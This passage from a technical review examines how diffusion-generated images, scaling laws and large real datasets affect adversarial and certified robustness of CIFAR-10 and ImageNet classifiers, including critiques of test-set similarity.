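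A better generator can replace a very large number of images. With one million EDM images and 400 epochs, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.35%, nearly the same as the 63.38% it reached with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. The EDM run also benefited from filtering and from labels supplied by the generator, so the difference in FID may not fully explain why it needed so many fewer images and epochs. Both generators learned from the same 50,000 real images, so the number of real samples cannot explain the difference between the runs.

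### Guiding the generator towards separable images

FID rewards images that resemble the real distribution, but the most useful training images might be different from typical real ones. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argue that generated classes should be easier to tell apart than real ones. Their theory uses the Gaussian model in which the two classes have centres θ\* and −θ\*. They move the generated classes' centres to cθ\* and −cθ\*, so that a value of c above 1 pushes the classes further apart while the noise stays the same. A classifier built from n real examples labels the generated points. Under certain conditions, the expected robust error is then at most 0.1% if the number of generated points ñ satisfies

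$$\tilde n\;\ge\;\frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the requirement Carmon and colleagues derived for unlabelled real points, divided by c. Doubling the distance between the classes halves the number of points the theorem requires. With a larger c, the signal is stronger relative to the noise in each point, and the first classifier also makes fewer labelling errors.

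In simulations with 100 dimensions, ten generated points with c = 1.5 gave an average robust accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 68.4% for ten real points and 75.2% for twenty. In two dimensions, generated points did little or no better than real ones, and in one setting they did slightly worse. The simulated generator had an advantage that no practical generator has, because its class centres lay exactly in the direction of θ\*, which the learner is trying to find.

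For photographs, Ouyang and colleagues have to approximate this separation with a contrastive loss, which is small when an image's features are similar to those of a chosen partner and different from those of the other images in the batch. Let f(x) be the features that a pretrained classifier computes for an image x. In its simplest form, the loss for an image x_a with partner x_p is

$$\ell(x_a,x_p)=-\log\frac{g(x_a,x_p)}{\sum_{k\neq a}g(x_a,x_k)},\qquad g(x,x')=e^{f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau}$$

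where τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If e_θ(x_t, t) is the noise that the diffusion model predicts in the unfinished image x_t at step t, the guided version replaces it with

$$e_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

Removing this combined quantity denoises the image and moves it in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight λ controls the strength of the guidance, and the diffusion model needs no retraining. Starting from the same noise, guidance made some images more colourful and changed the class of others. Another version of the loss concentrates on images from other classes that have similar features, since these are the hardest to separate.

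The gains from guidance on CIFAR-10 are small. Ouyang and colleagues compared guided and unguided images for two sampling methods and three pool sizes (50,000, 200,000 and 1 million), with three runs of a WRN-28-10 per setting. Guidance changed robust accuracy by between −0.12 and +0.71 points. With 50,000 images from DDPM, accuracy fell slightly, from 56.30% to 56.18%, although they write that guidance helped at every pool size. Several differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

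Guidance also did little, if anything, to reduce the number of images needed. With 200,000 guided images, the network reached 58.24% or 58.62%, depending on the sampling method, while a million unguided images gave 59.85% or 59.03%. On a dataset of traffic signs, generated images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, and guidance added only 0.26 points more. The theorem may be correct and still have little effect in practice, because the guidance comes from a classifier's features, which indicate the right direction less accurately than θ\* does.

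Wang and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that generated images help because some of them are hard to classify robustly. Their evidence is that the network's accuracy on its training images falls as the pool grows. But this accuracy would also fall if the network had fewer chances to memorise each image, so the drop is weak evidence that hard images are the useful ones.

In a smaller experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained every classifier on 5,000 handwritten digits, so the number of images cannot explain differences in robust accuracy. They varied the mixture of real MNIST digits and generated ones. To avoid giving the generator extra information, they trained it only on the real digits in each mixture. They report that generated digits improved robust accuracy even when the classifier trained on no real ones, so 5,000 generated digits were better training data than the 5,000 real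 digits used to train the generator. However, the appendix mentions a pretrained diffusion model, so the generator may have seen other digits.

### Certified training

The experiments so far all use adversarial training, where much of the benefit of generated images comes from reducing robust overfitting. Certified training provides a comparison without this problem. It uses a network built so that a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount, rather than training on attacked images. If the top class leads the others by a large enough margin, this limit proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper bound.

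Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added EDM images to the training of four certified network designs. They used pools of 1, 5 and 10 million images generated by Wang and colleagues, and these images made up 70% of each epoch. They drew the 1 million pool at random from the 5 million images, without filtering by a classifier, so pool size is not confounded with selection.

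The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, from 36.50% to 41.78% certified accuracy, for a network design called SortNet under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 36.50% baseline is weak because it omits dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. The best SortNet without generated images used dropout and reached 39.72% in the same study, so the gain over it is about two points. On CIFAR-100, SortNet without dropout improved from 9.20% to 17.28%.

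LOT, a design for ℓ2 perturbations, provides a fairer test of generated images because its baseline is close to the best available. With these images, the certified accuracy of its largest version rose from 64.39% to 69.05% under an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Clean accuracy rose by a similar amount, 4.8 points, so the images seem to have helped LOT with ordinary classification and not specifically with robustness.

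These gains can't come from preventing robust overfitting, because certified accuracy at the last epoch was within half a point of its best value in all of Altstidl and colleagues' certified runs. Generated images can therefore help even when accuracy doesn't decline late in training.

The size of the pool hardly affected accuracy. After 6,000 epochs, SortNet without dropout reached 41.76% with 1 million images, 41.52% with 5 million and 41.78% with 10 million. Such a run draws 210 million generated images, enough to use each image in the smallest pool 210 times and each one in the largest 21 times. The plateau therefore can't be due to images in the larger pools going unused, and heavy repetition did no visible harm. For LOT, results with pools of 1, 5 and 10 million also differed by no more than about half a point. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning-rate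 schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

Training length had a more consistent effect. Tripling it from 200 to 600 epochs improved the smallest LOT network by only 0.4 points without generated images, but by 1.9 points with a million of them. Longer training also helps more with generated images in adversarial training, although robust overfitting did not limit the longer LOT runs.

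Altstidl and colleagues explain the gains by the generalization gap, which they measure as the difference in clean accuracy between training and test images. Generated images improved certified accuracy more in networks that had a larger gap without them. Removing dropout from SortNet widened the gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. But with generated images, the version without dropout performed better. Each of the three pools closed most of the gap, and Altstidl and colleagues expect further images to make no difference once the gap is closed.

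If a network does about equally well on training and test images, most of its test error is also present on the training images. More samples of the same kind can't reduce that error much, but longer training or a larger network can. This may apply to the WRN-28-10, since Wang and colleagues report that enlarging the pool beyond 500,000 images did not further narrow its train–test gap in clean or robust accuracy.

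The argument is weaker for certified accuracy because the gap is measured on clean images. SortNet's certified accuracy rose by five points while its clean test accuracy stayed at about 55%. The improvement came from proofs that cover larger perturbations around unseen images, which a gap in clean accuracy does not measure.

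## Scaling laws fitted to training runs

The effects of the number of images, the training length, the network size and the generator's quality depend on one another, so changing one setting at a time gives an incomplete picture. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from these settings together. Researchers can use it to estimate how much of the remaining error comes from each setting. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the most detailed scaling laws for CIFAR-10.

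### The training runs

The researchers trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, using only generated images. The images came from EDM, from PFGM++ (a relative of diffusion models) and from discriminator guidance (DG), which steers a diffusion model with a second network. They ran EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps, which together with PFGM++ and DG makes seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. For four settings they trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and for the other three on 5, 10 and 30 million. This grid has 232 combinations, and the whole study has 238 runs.

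Each network saw each image about once, as is usual in scaling studies of language models. Training followed the method Wang and colleagues had used with EDM images in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the TRADES loss.

### The fitted law

Their main formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as images are added, and E′ remains however large both become. The form comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study of language models. Bartoldson and colleagues added the effect of generator quality by letting two of the constants depend on FID:

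$$E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon},\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

They obtained these values:

$$A=6.69,\quad B=9.89,\quad E=0.48,\quad \alpha=0.24,\quad \beta=0.23,\quad \epsilon=0.16,\quad \zeta=-0.28$$

Because the exponents are small, doubling the number of parameters reduces the first term by only about 15%, and doubling the number of images reduces the second by about the same amount.

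The fitting had two stages. Runs on DG images, which had the best FID, determined A, B, E, α and β. With these fixed, runs on EDM images made in 7, 10 and 20 steps determined ε and ζ. The law then accurately predicted the losses on two sets of images not used in the fitting, one from PFGM++ and one from EDM with 6 steps. It fitted poorly for the worst images, which were made in 5 steps.

Bartoldson and colleagues also left out networks below 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these networks did worse than the formula predicts. This excluded 12 of the 40 runs on DG images. Including them hardly changes the constants (E becomes 0.49), but the law fits small networks with long training less well than large ones.

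### How the shortfall divides

To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the runs on DG images:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Consider a WRN-70-16, with N = 267 million, trained on D = 50 million images with an FID of 1.65. The published constants give E′ = 0.561 and B′ = 7.53, and the predicted loss is

$$L=0.064+0.128+0.561=0.752$$

On the line, this corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 69%, about 31 points short of 100%. The paper does not break down this shortfall, but the breakdown in the table can be calculated from the paper's constants.

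| Source of the shortfall | Term | Loss | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | B′/D^β | 0.128 | 9.6 |
| Network size | A/N^α | 0.064 | 4.8 |
| Generator quality | E′ − E | 0.081 | 6.1 |
| Irreducible error | E | 0.480 | 10.2 |

The irreducible error is the largest part of the loss, but it lowers accuracy by only 10 points. This is because the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34, and only the loss above that reduces accuracy.

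Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in D removes 41% of what is left of the second term. For this network and generator, going from 5 million to 50 million images adds 6.7 points, going to 500 million adds another 3.9, and going to 5 billion adds another 2.3. All further images together could add only 3.3 points. Even so, at 50 million images, the limited number of images is still a larger source of error than network size.

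These accuracies are under PGD and would be about a point lower under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% under AutoAttack in a run for which the law predicts 70.5% under PGD, if D is 100 million, the number of images processed in 2,000 epochs. Allowing for the difference between the attacks, the prediction is about a point too low. That is fairly close, given that a fifth of the images in that run were real and the law was fitted to runs without real images.

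### What the number of images stands for

Because each image appears about once in the fitted runs, D is both the number of unique images and the training length. The grid cannot separate their effects, so the 9.6 points in the table could come from too few unique images or too little training.

The fixed-pool experiments of Wang and colleagues help to show whether D means unique images or images processed. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 1,600 epochs on a pool of 5 million generated images, processing 80 million images in total, real ones included, and reached 66.34% under AutoAttack. For this run, the law predicts 59.6% under PGD if D means unique images and 67.1% if it means images processed. The second prediction is very close to the measured accuracy after allowing for PGD being the weaker attack, so D clearly behaves like training length in this case.

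Repeated images aren't quite as good as new ones. Increasing training from 400 to 1,600 epochs improved the WRN-28-10 by 2.3 points with a pool of 5 million images and by 2.9 points with 20 million. The law predicts a gain of 3.2 points for the same fourfold increase if every image is new. The comparison is approximate because the batch size also changed and a WRN-28-10 trained for this long is in the range that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of their fit. Still, most of the 9.6 points probably comes from insufficient training, and a smaller part from repetition.

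Neither part measures a shortage of samples in the theorems' sense. The generators learned CIFAR-10 from its 50,000 training images, and that number is the same for every run in the grid, so the law has no term for real samples. If a shortage of them limits robust accuracy, its effect must be included in other terms, most plausibly in the generator's remaining errors.

### The value of a better generator

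At this scale, a better generator would gain less than the 6.1 points attributed to generator quality. The exponent ζ is negative, so B′ rises when FID falls. Perfect images would eliminate the table's third row but increase the first from 9.6 to 12.6 points, for a net gain of only about 3 points. Gaining the full 6.1 points would require unlimited images. The benefits of good images and long training thus depend on each other, much as those of a larger pool and longer training did in the controlled experiments.

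The formula is unreliable for small datasets. Below about 2.3 million images, it implies that an FID of 1.65 gives higher accuracy than a perfect FID of zero. This is an artefact of extending the formula below 5 million images, the smallest number in the grid. Wang and colleagues found that lower FIDs generally gave higher accuracy with a million images.

Extending the scaling law to an FID of zero is also risky. The three settings that determined ε and ζ all use EDM, sampled in 7, 10 or 20 steps, so they differ in how finely they sample, not in what the generator has learned about photographs. The errors that remain at 20 steps may have other causes, such as training data that lacked an unusual view of a truck, and nobody knows whether removing them would have the same effect per unit of FID. A generator that merely copied the training set would also have an FID of zero.

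### Smaller networks and more images

The law can be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training these networks takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, compared with 6·N·D for language models. The factor is much larger because attacked training needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image, and because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image.

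Since the cost depends on the product of N and D, making the network 1% larger costs as much as adding 1% more images. The best division is reached when both changes lower the loss equally:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

For a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.025. Adding images would therefore help about 1.6 times as much as enlarging the network. The network in the 2023 record run was too large for its training length.

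Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same amount of computation as the 2023 run. That works out to about 340 million images. The network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly a percentage point more than the WRN-70-16, although it has less than a third as many parameters. The result confirms a prediction the researchers made before training the network, so it is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing runs.

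Under the fitted law, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases, with N growing as the 0.48th power of computation and D as the 0.52nd. When the images are poor, adding more of them helps less, and more of the budget should go to network size. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted separate trends to each generator and found that for EDM with 5 steps, which produces poor images, the best network size grew as the 0.73rd power of computation and the number of images only as the 0.27th.

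The optimum is also fairly flat. A network half the recommended size can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation, which means training on about 2.2 times as many images. Someone who will use the network many times may well prefer the smaller one, because each use takes less computation.

The record of 73.71% came from a larger run, in which a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters processed 500 million images. One in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest came from a pool of 300 million unique generated images. Each real image therefore appeared about 1,250 times, while most generated images appeared once or twice. The law predicts 73.6% under PGD for a run of this size, again about a point too low. No run in the main grid had more than 100 million images, so the law is still reasonably accurate at five times the range used to fit it.

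Another network was trained on 300 million generated images, each used once, and no real images. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy, higher than the 2023 record, set by a WRN-70-16 trained on both generated and real images.

### The predicted ceiling

With perfect images and unlimited N and D, the loss falls to E = 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% on the accuracy line. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and they cite their estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, as support. The prediction from the training runs is much less certain than this close agreement suggests.

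The line relating accuracy to loss is one source of uncertainty. It fits the measured runs well, with an R² of 0.98, but using it at a loss of 0.48 extrapolates far beyond the data, since even the largest network trained on 100 million DG images has a predicted loss of about 0.73. The relationship cannot stay linear all the way to zero loss, where the line gives an accuracy of 126%. The TRADES loss also counts any change in the network's output, including a drop in confidence that leaves the predicted class the same, so a loss that cannot fall further does not necessarily mean that the network must misclassify some images.

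Whether there is a floor at all depends on the formula. Besides the law above, which they call Approach 2, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two others. Approach 1 is a plain power law relating the lowest loss to the amount of computation, with no floor. Approach 3 has a floor and also lets poor image quality limit the benefit of more images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

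Here Q and κ are constants that set how strongly poor images limit the gain. As D grows, B/D approaches zero, but the FID term remains. Approach 3 fits all seven generator settings at once, including the one with 5 steps.

With PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, Approach 1 predicts a loss of 0.50, Approach 2 a loss of 0.61, and Approach 3 a loss of 0.63. On the accuracy line, these correspond to about 88%, 80% and 79%. Approach 1's prediction is below 0.56, the loss at which Approach 2 levels off for these images as computation increases. The two approaches therefore contradict each other, and the existing runs cannot resolve the disagreement, because 10²⁵ operations is about 40,000 times the computation of the largest run in the grid. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the approaches as broadly in agreement, which is fair for the choice of network size but not for the limit on accuracy.

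Even the two approaches that include an irreducible loss predict different maximum accuracies. With perfect images, Approach 3 has an irreducible loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8% accuracy, three points below Approach 2. With DG images and everything else unlimited, Approach 2 predicts about 84% and Approach 3 about 79%. Only one of the formulas predicts a limit close to human accuracy.

The floor is also specific to one kind of network and training method. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs on only 50 million generated images. For a wide residual network of the same size and training length, the law predicts about 73.1% under the weaker PGD attack. After allowing for the difference between attacks, the transformer did nearly three points better, even though the repeated images should have put it at a disadvantage. Different architectures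 evidently need different constants. "Irreducible" here means that more parameters and images don't remove the error from wide residual networks trained in this way, though a different network or training method might remove some of it.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors, assuming perfect images. According to the published constants, the best use of that computation would be to train a network of 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images, which would reach 88.7%. The formula's limit is 89.8%, which puts human accuracy slightly out of reach even with infinite computation, though rounding of the constants could account for part of the difference. The estimate is also very sensitive to the target, since an accuracy of 88% would take only about an eightieth of the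 computation. It shows convincingly that scaling up present methods is impractical, but the exact number means little.

### Computation without longer training

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found an even smaller return on computation. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and use of weight averaging. Some runs also trained on a million DDPM images. Training lasted 100 or 400 epochs.

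They divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and found that accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.01. Ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. The exponent is rounded to two decimals, so the gain could be from about 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The fit is moderate, with an R² of 0.76.

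These results differ from those of Bartoldson and colleagues partly because the two studies used their computation differently. Starting from the amount of computation used for the 2023 record, Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 3 points from ten times as much, provided that half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) goes into more images. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images or trained beyond 400 epochs. Their extra computation went mostly into larger networks and more attack steps, so the error from short training remained. Their formula also has no floor and does not separate the effect of images from that of network size. It is therefore a poor basis for judging whether samples or anything else limits robustness, though it is reasonable evidence against only enlarging the network.

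In the runs without generated images, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference to robust accuracy. With generated images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. A regression model that predicted the accuracy of unseen configurations relied most on whether generated images were present, the loss and the number of parameters.

Debenedetti and colleagues failed to reproduce the 63.58% robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues had reported for a WRN-70-16 trained with a million DDPM images. Their own run, with apparently the same settings, reached 59.92%, and no run in the study exceeded 60.14%. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their scaling law predicts from 100 times as much computation. They rebuilt the training code from the published descriptions and the released code, checked it carefully and could not find the cause. Small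 details of training can matter as much as large changes in scale, and the constants of any scaling law hold only for the training code that produced them.

### Real images by the million

Experiments with generated images cannot show how new photographs would affect a model, so studies with large real datasets are a useful comparison. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's correctly classified images that it gets wrong after an attack. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

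Larger models usually have larger training sets, however, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times as many images fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times as many parameters remained at 12.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of data thus came from the larger models trained on it. Image quality also varied. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images.

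This is weak evidence about robust accuracy in the sense used for CIFAR-10. The attacks changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the image, added objects, blurred or otherwise corrupted the picture, or replaced it with an artistic version of the same class. These changes are easy to see, no perturbation budget limits them, and none of the attacks uses the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks for later work. The comparison mainly tests ordinary models on unusual images, and a model can learn to handle those without withstanding an attacker who searches for its weak points.

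Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used adversarial training on as many as 1.3 billion real images. Their method, AdvXL, makes this computationally feasible by training first on reduced images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption. A text encoder from a CLIP-type model, already trained to relate images to text, encodes the captions and stays fixed during training.

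Two of their runs used different numbers of distinct images but the same training length, measured in total images processed. A ViT-L/16 (a large vision transformer) trained on ImageNet's usual 1.28 million images reached 54.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. Adding ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million real photographs, raised this by 1.4 points, to 56.1%. Lengthening the first stage of training to process about three times as many images from the larger collection raised accuracy by another 2.2 points, to 58.3%.

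This result resembles the one on CIFAR-10, where ten times as many generated images at fixed training length also added little and longer training added more. The ImageNet-21K images were new photographs, so the small gain cannot be due to a generator recycling old information. But ImageNet-21K has 19,000 classes, and most of its images show something outside the 1,000 classes of the test. Ten times as many images from the test distribution might have helped more.

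Larger networks benefited more from the larger dataset. On ImageNet's usual training set, a ViT-H/14 scored only 0.2 points higher than the ViT-L/16, but with ImageNet-21K and the longer schedule it scored 2.2 points higher. The larger network also trained against slightly stronger attacks in both cases. The same ViT-H/14 design reached 68.2% with web images, 13.3 points more than with ImageNet alone. That run had about a thousand times as many unique images, but its first stage was also 20 times as long, so the gain cannot be credited to the images alone. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation.

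The largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, up from a previous best of 59.6%. It used about 12 times as much computation as the earlier network, even with the more efficient method. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training on image–text pairs to CLIP's own pre-training and then to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

Training with generated images has since reached an ImageNet score close to the one AdvXL reached with more than a billion web images. Wu, Huang and colleagues increased both the number of generated images and the size of the network, and report 71.54% under AutoAttack (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, 2025). The training loss oscillated and the network began to overfit, so they also had to change the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, though, enough generated images had stopped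 robust overfitting by themselves. The ImageNet score would be evidence that ImageNet's own photographs are enough only if the generator and the classifier had learned from no others.

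## Inspections of the generated images and of the networks trained on them

Accuracy figures alone give little indication of why generated images help, so several groups have examined the images or the features that networks learn from them. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) question whether the gains are real. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, they argue that generated images raise benchmark scores partly because they resemble the test images.

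### Similarity to the test images

Pan and colleagues compared images by their features, the values a network computes from an image, rather than by their pixels. They report that large generated sets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images, and that generated data helps most on the test images it most closely resembles. They also found that training on a small share of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them. In their view, the networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images, so benchmarks may overstate robustness.

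The greater similarity is partly due to the larger number of images, as Pan and colleagues recognise. If features vary in k independent directions, the distance from a test image to its closest match among n images shrinks roughly as n^{−1/k}. With k = 20, making the set 1,000 times as large brings the closest match about 29% nearer. Fifty million new photographs would show the same effect, and nobody would call that an unfair advantage.

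Similarity between generated and test images can't by itself inflate a score either. The generator was not trained on the test images, so its images can resemble them only through what it learned about the whole distribution 𝒟. If the test images are independent samples from 𝒟 and played no part in any choice during training, accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on 𝒟, however close the matches are. A new test image would on average have equally close matches, which is the coverage a larger training set is meant to provide.

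Researchers have used the test images to make some choices, such as the number of sampling steps. This can inflate scores slightly. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 0.46 points. If the errors of eight equally good settings were independent, picking the best one would add about 0.65 points on average. The actual inflation is smaller because similar networks fail on the same images. The gains from generated images are many times larger than this inflation.

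The link between similarity and benefit could also have a harmless explanation. Most learning methods do better on inputs close to their training examples, so new photographs would probably also help most on the test images they resemble.

### What the most similar 1% can show

One per cent of 50 million images is 500,000, about the number at which robust accuracy starts to saturate in short training runs. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, training on 500,000 images chosen without regard to the test images gave robust accuracy within two points of training on all 50 million. The 1% result therefore supports Pan and colleagues' argument only to the extent that the most similar images do better than a random 1%.

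Small pools fall further behind the full set in longer runs, so matching it after 2,000 epochs would be much more surprising than matching it after 400.

Even if the 1% of generated images most similar to test photographs did better than a random 1%, the reason could be either their similarity to the test set or their realism. Sehwag and colleagues used a network trained to detect generated images to score the realism of six million images from the diffusion model DDPM. They split the images by score into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between groups, and the most realistic images gave the best results. Images that resemble test photographs are likely to be realistic in general, so a second control is needed, the 1% of generated images most similar to real photographs outside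 the test set.

Selecting images by their similarity to the test set also leaks information about the test images into the training set, which is the problem that Pan and colleagues want to expose. The 500,000 selected images amount to 50 for each of the 10,000 test images. In a 400-epoch run with the mixture used by Wang and colleagues, the network would train on each selected image about 28 times, compared with an average of 0.28 times if it drew from all 50 million. If near-duplicates were the main source of the gains, training on them a hundred times as often should raise the score well above that of the full set. The selected images give only comparable robustness, which suggests that near-duplicates are not the main source.

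### Results on other test images

A newly collected test set would settle whether the 10,000 benchmark images are special. If they are, new images from the same distribution would have fewer close matches among the generated images, and networks trained on generated images would lose more accuracy on the new images than other networks would. Collecting such a set is difficult because 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, is no longer available. It would be simpler to set aside 10,000 training images before training the generator and use them as a second test set.

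Several newer test sets exist for the CIFAR-10 classes, but none is a perfect substitute for the original. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes CIFAR-10.1, one of the best known, as unseen but shifted in distribution. A lower score on it doesn't prove that the original score was inflated, since the new images may be harder or different. To check for inflation, one has to compare how much accuracy different networks lose on the new set.

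Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) make such a comparison in *OODRobustBench*, a study of 706 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked each network on its dataset's ordinary test images and on shifted ones, using MM5, an attack that gives results similar to AutoAttack but runs about 32 times faster. For CIFAR-10, half of the score on shifted images comes from four other test sets (CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC and CIFAR-10-R) and half from CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The table shows six networks from different stages of the benchmark record, with drops calculated from the published scores.

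| Network | Extra images | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, shifted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 52.6% | 31.6% | 21.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | real | 59.8% | 36.7% | 23.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | real | 66.0% | 42.5% | 23.5 |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 66.2% | 42.7% | 23.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 67.3% | 42.3% | 25.0 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 |

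The two networks that lost 23.5 points on the shifted images share an architecture and have almost the same score on CIFAR-10, but one was trained with extra photographs and the other with DDPM images. The equal drops suggest that similarity between the DDPM images and the test images did not inflate the second network's score, because an inflated score should have dropped more.

The result for EDM, the newer diffusion model, is less reassuring. Replacing DDPM images with EDM images raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.7 on the shifted images, while its clean accuracy rose by 4.5 and 5.4 points, respectively. More of the robust gain carried over for the WRN-28-10. The network trained with EDM images has higher robust accuracy than the one trained with extra photographs, by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on the shifted images, though the training methods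 also differ.

A plausible explanation is that EDM's images match CIFAR-10's own distribution more closely, which helps less with foggy or blurred pictures. If so, the CIFAR-10 score correctly measures robustness on that distribution but exaggerates progress on photographs in general. Li and colleagues found that more robust networks generally lose more under these shifts, so the larger drop is not specific to generated images. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 make up only a quarter of the combined score, so separate results for them would better test Pan and colleagues' argument.

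On both datasets, a network's robustness under many of the shifts rises almost linearly with its robustness on the ordinary test images. According to the OODRobustBench website, *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, had already found the same relationship for three shifts, but among only 39 networks. Li and colleagues also looked for methods that give more robustness on shifted images than the trend predicts, and found that extra data gave little or no such benefit.

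### Copying and missing images

A generator might also copy its training images. This could not inflate test scores, because the classifier already has the originals, but it would make the number of generated images misleading.

The training results rule out wholesale copying. If EDM only reproduced its 50,000 training images, a pool of a million would contain at most 50,000 different images, and training on it would be much like training on CIFAR-10 for longer. Such training causes robust overfitting, yet the overfitting disappears when the pool contains 500,000 generated images. The first finding of Pan and colleagues is also evidence against wholesale copying, because a set of copies can't contain a closer match to any test image than the training set does. Neither result excludes occasional copying, which would slightly reduce the number of useful images but not affect the rest of the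 argument.

*On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) gives more direct evidence that a generator leaves things out. It compares 50,000 images from the class-conditional CIFAR-10 EDM with 50,000 real ones and measures recall, the probability that a real image falls within the distribution of generated ones. Recall fell markedly when the diffusion model generated the images, although people could hardly tell them from real ones. The two sets were the same size, so size can't explain the drop. EDM's images therefore don't fully cover its own training data.

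If the missing images are mostly unusual ones, sampling more from the same generator would fill the gap slowly or never. The coverage condition in Gowal and colleagues' theory would then fail in some regions, and networks would still have to learn about those regions from the real images.

### Whether generated images are easier to classify

A generator that misses unusual images should produce a set that is easier to classify. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) concluded that generated images are easier on average, because training accuracy rose faster when they trained on generated images. This evidence is indirect, since they did not compare the difficulty of individual images.

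Their experiments use certified training, which counts a prediction only if a proof rules out every attack within the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, their network reached 69.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with real images alone, 75.4% with EDM images alone, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.0%, 47.6% and 50.1%.

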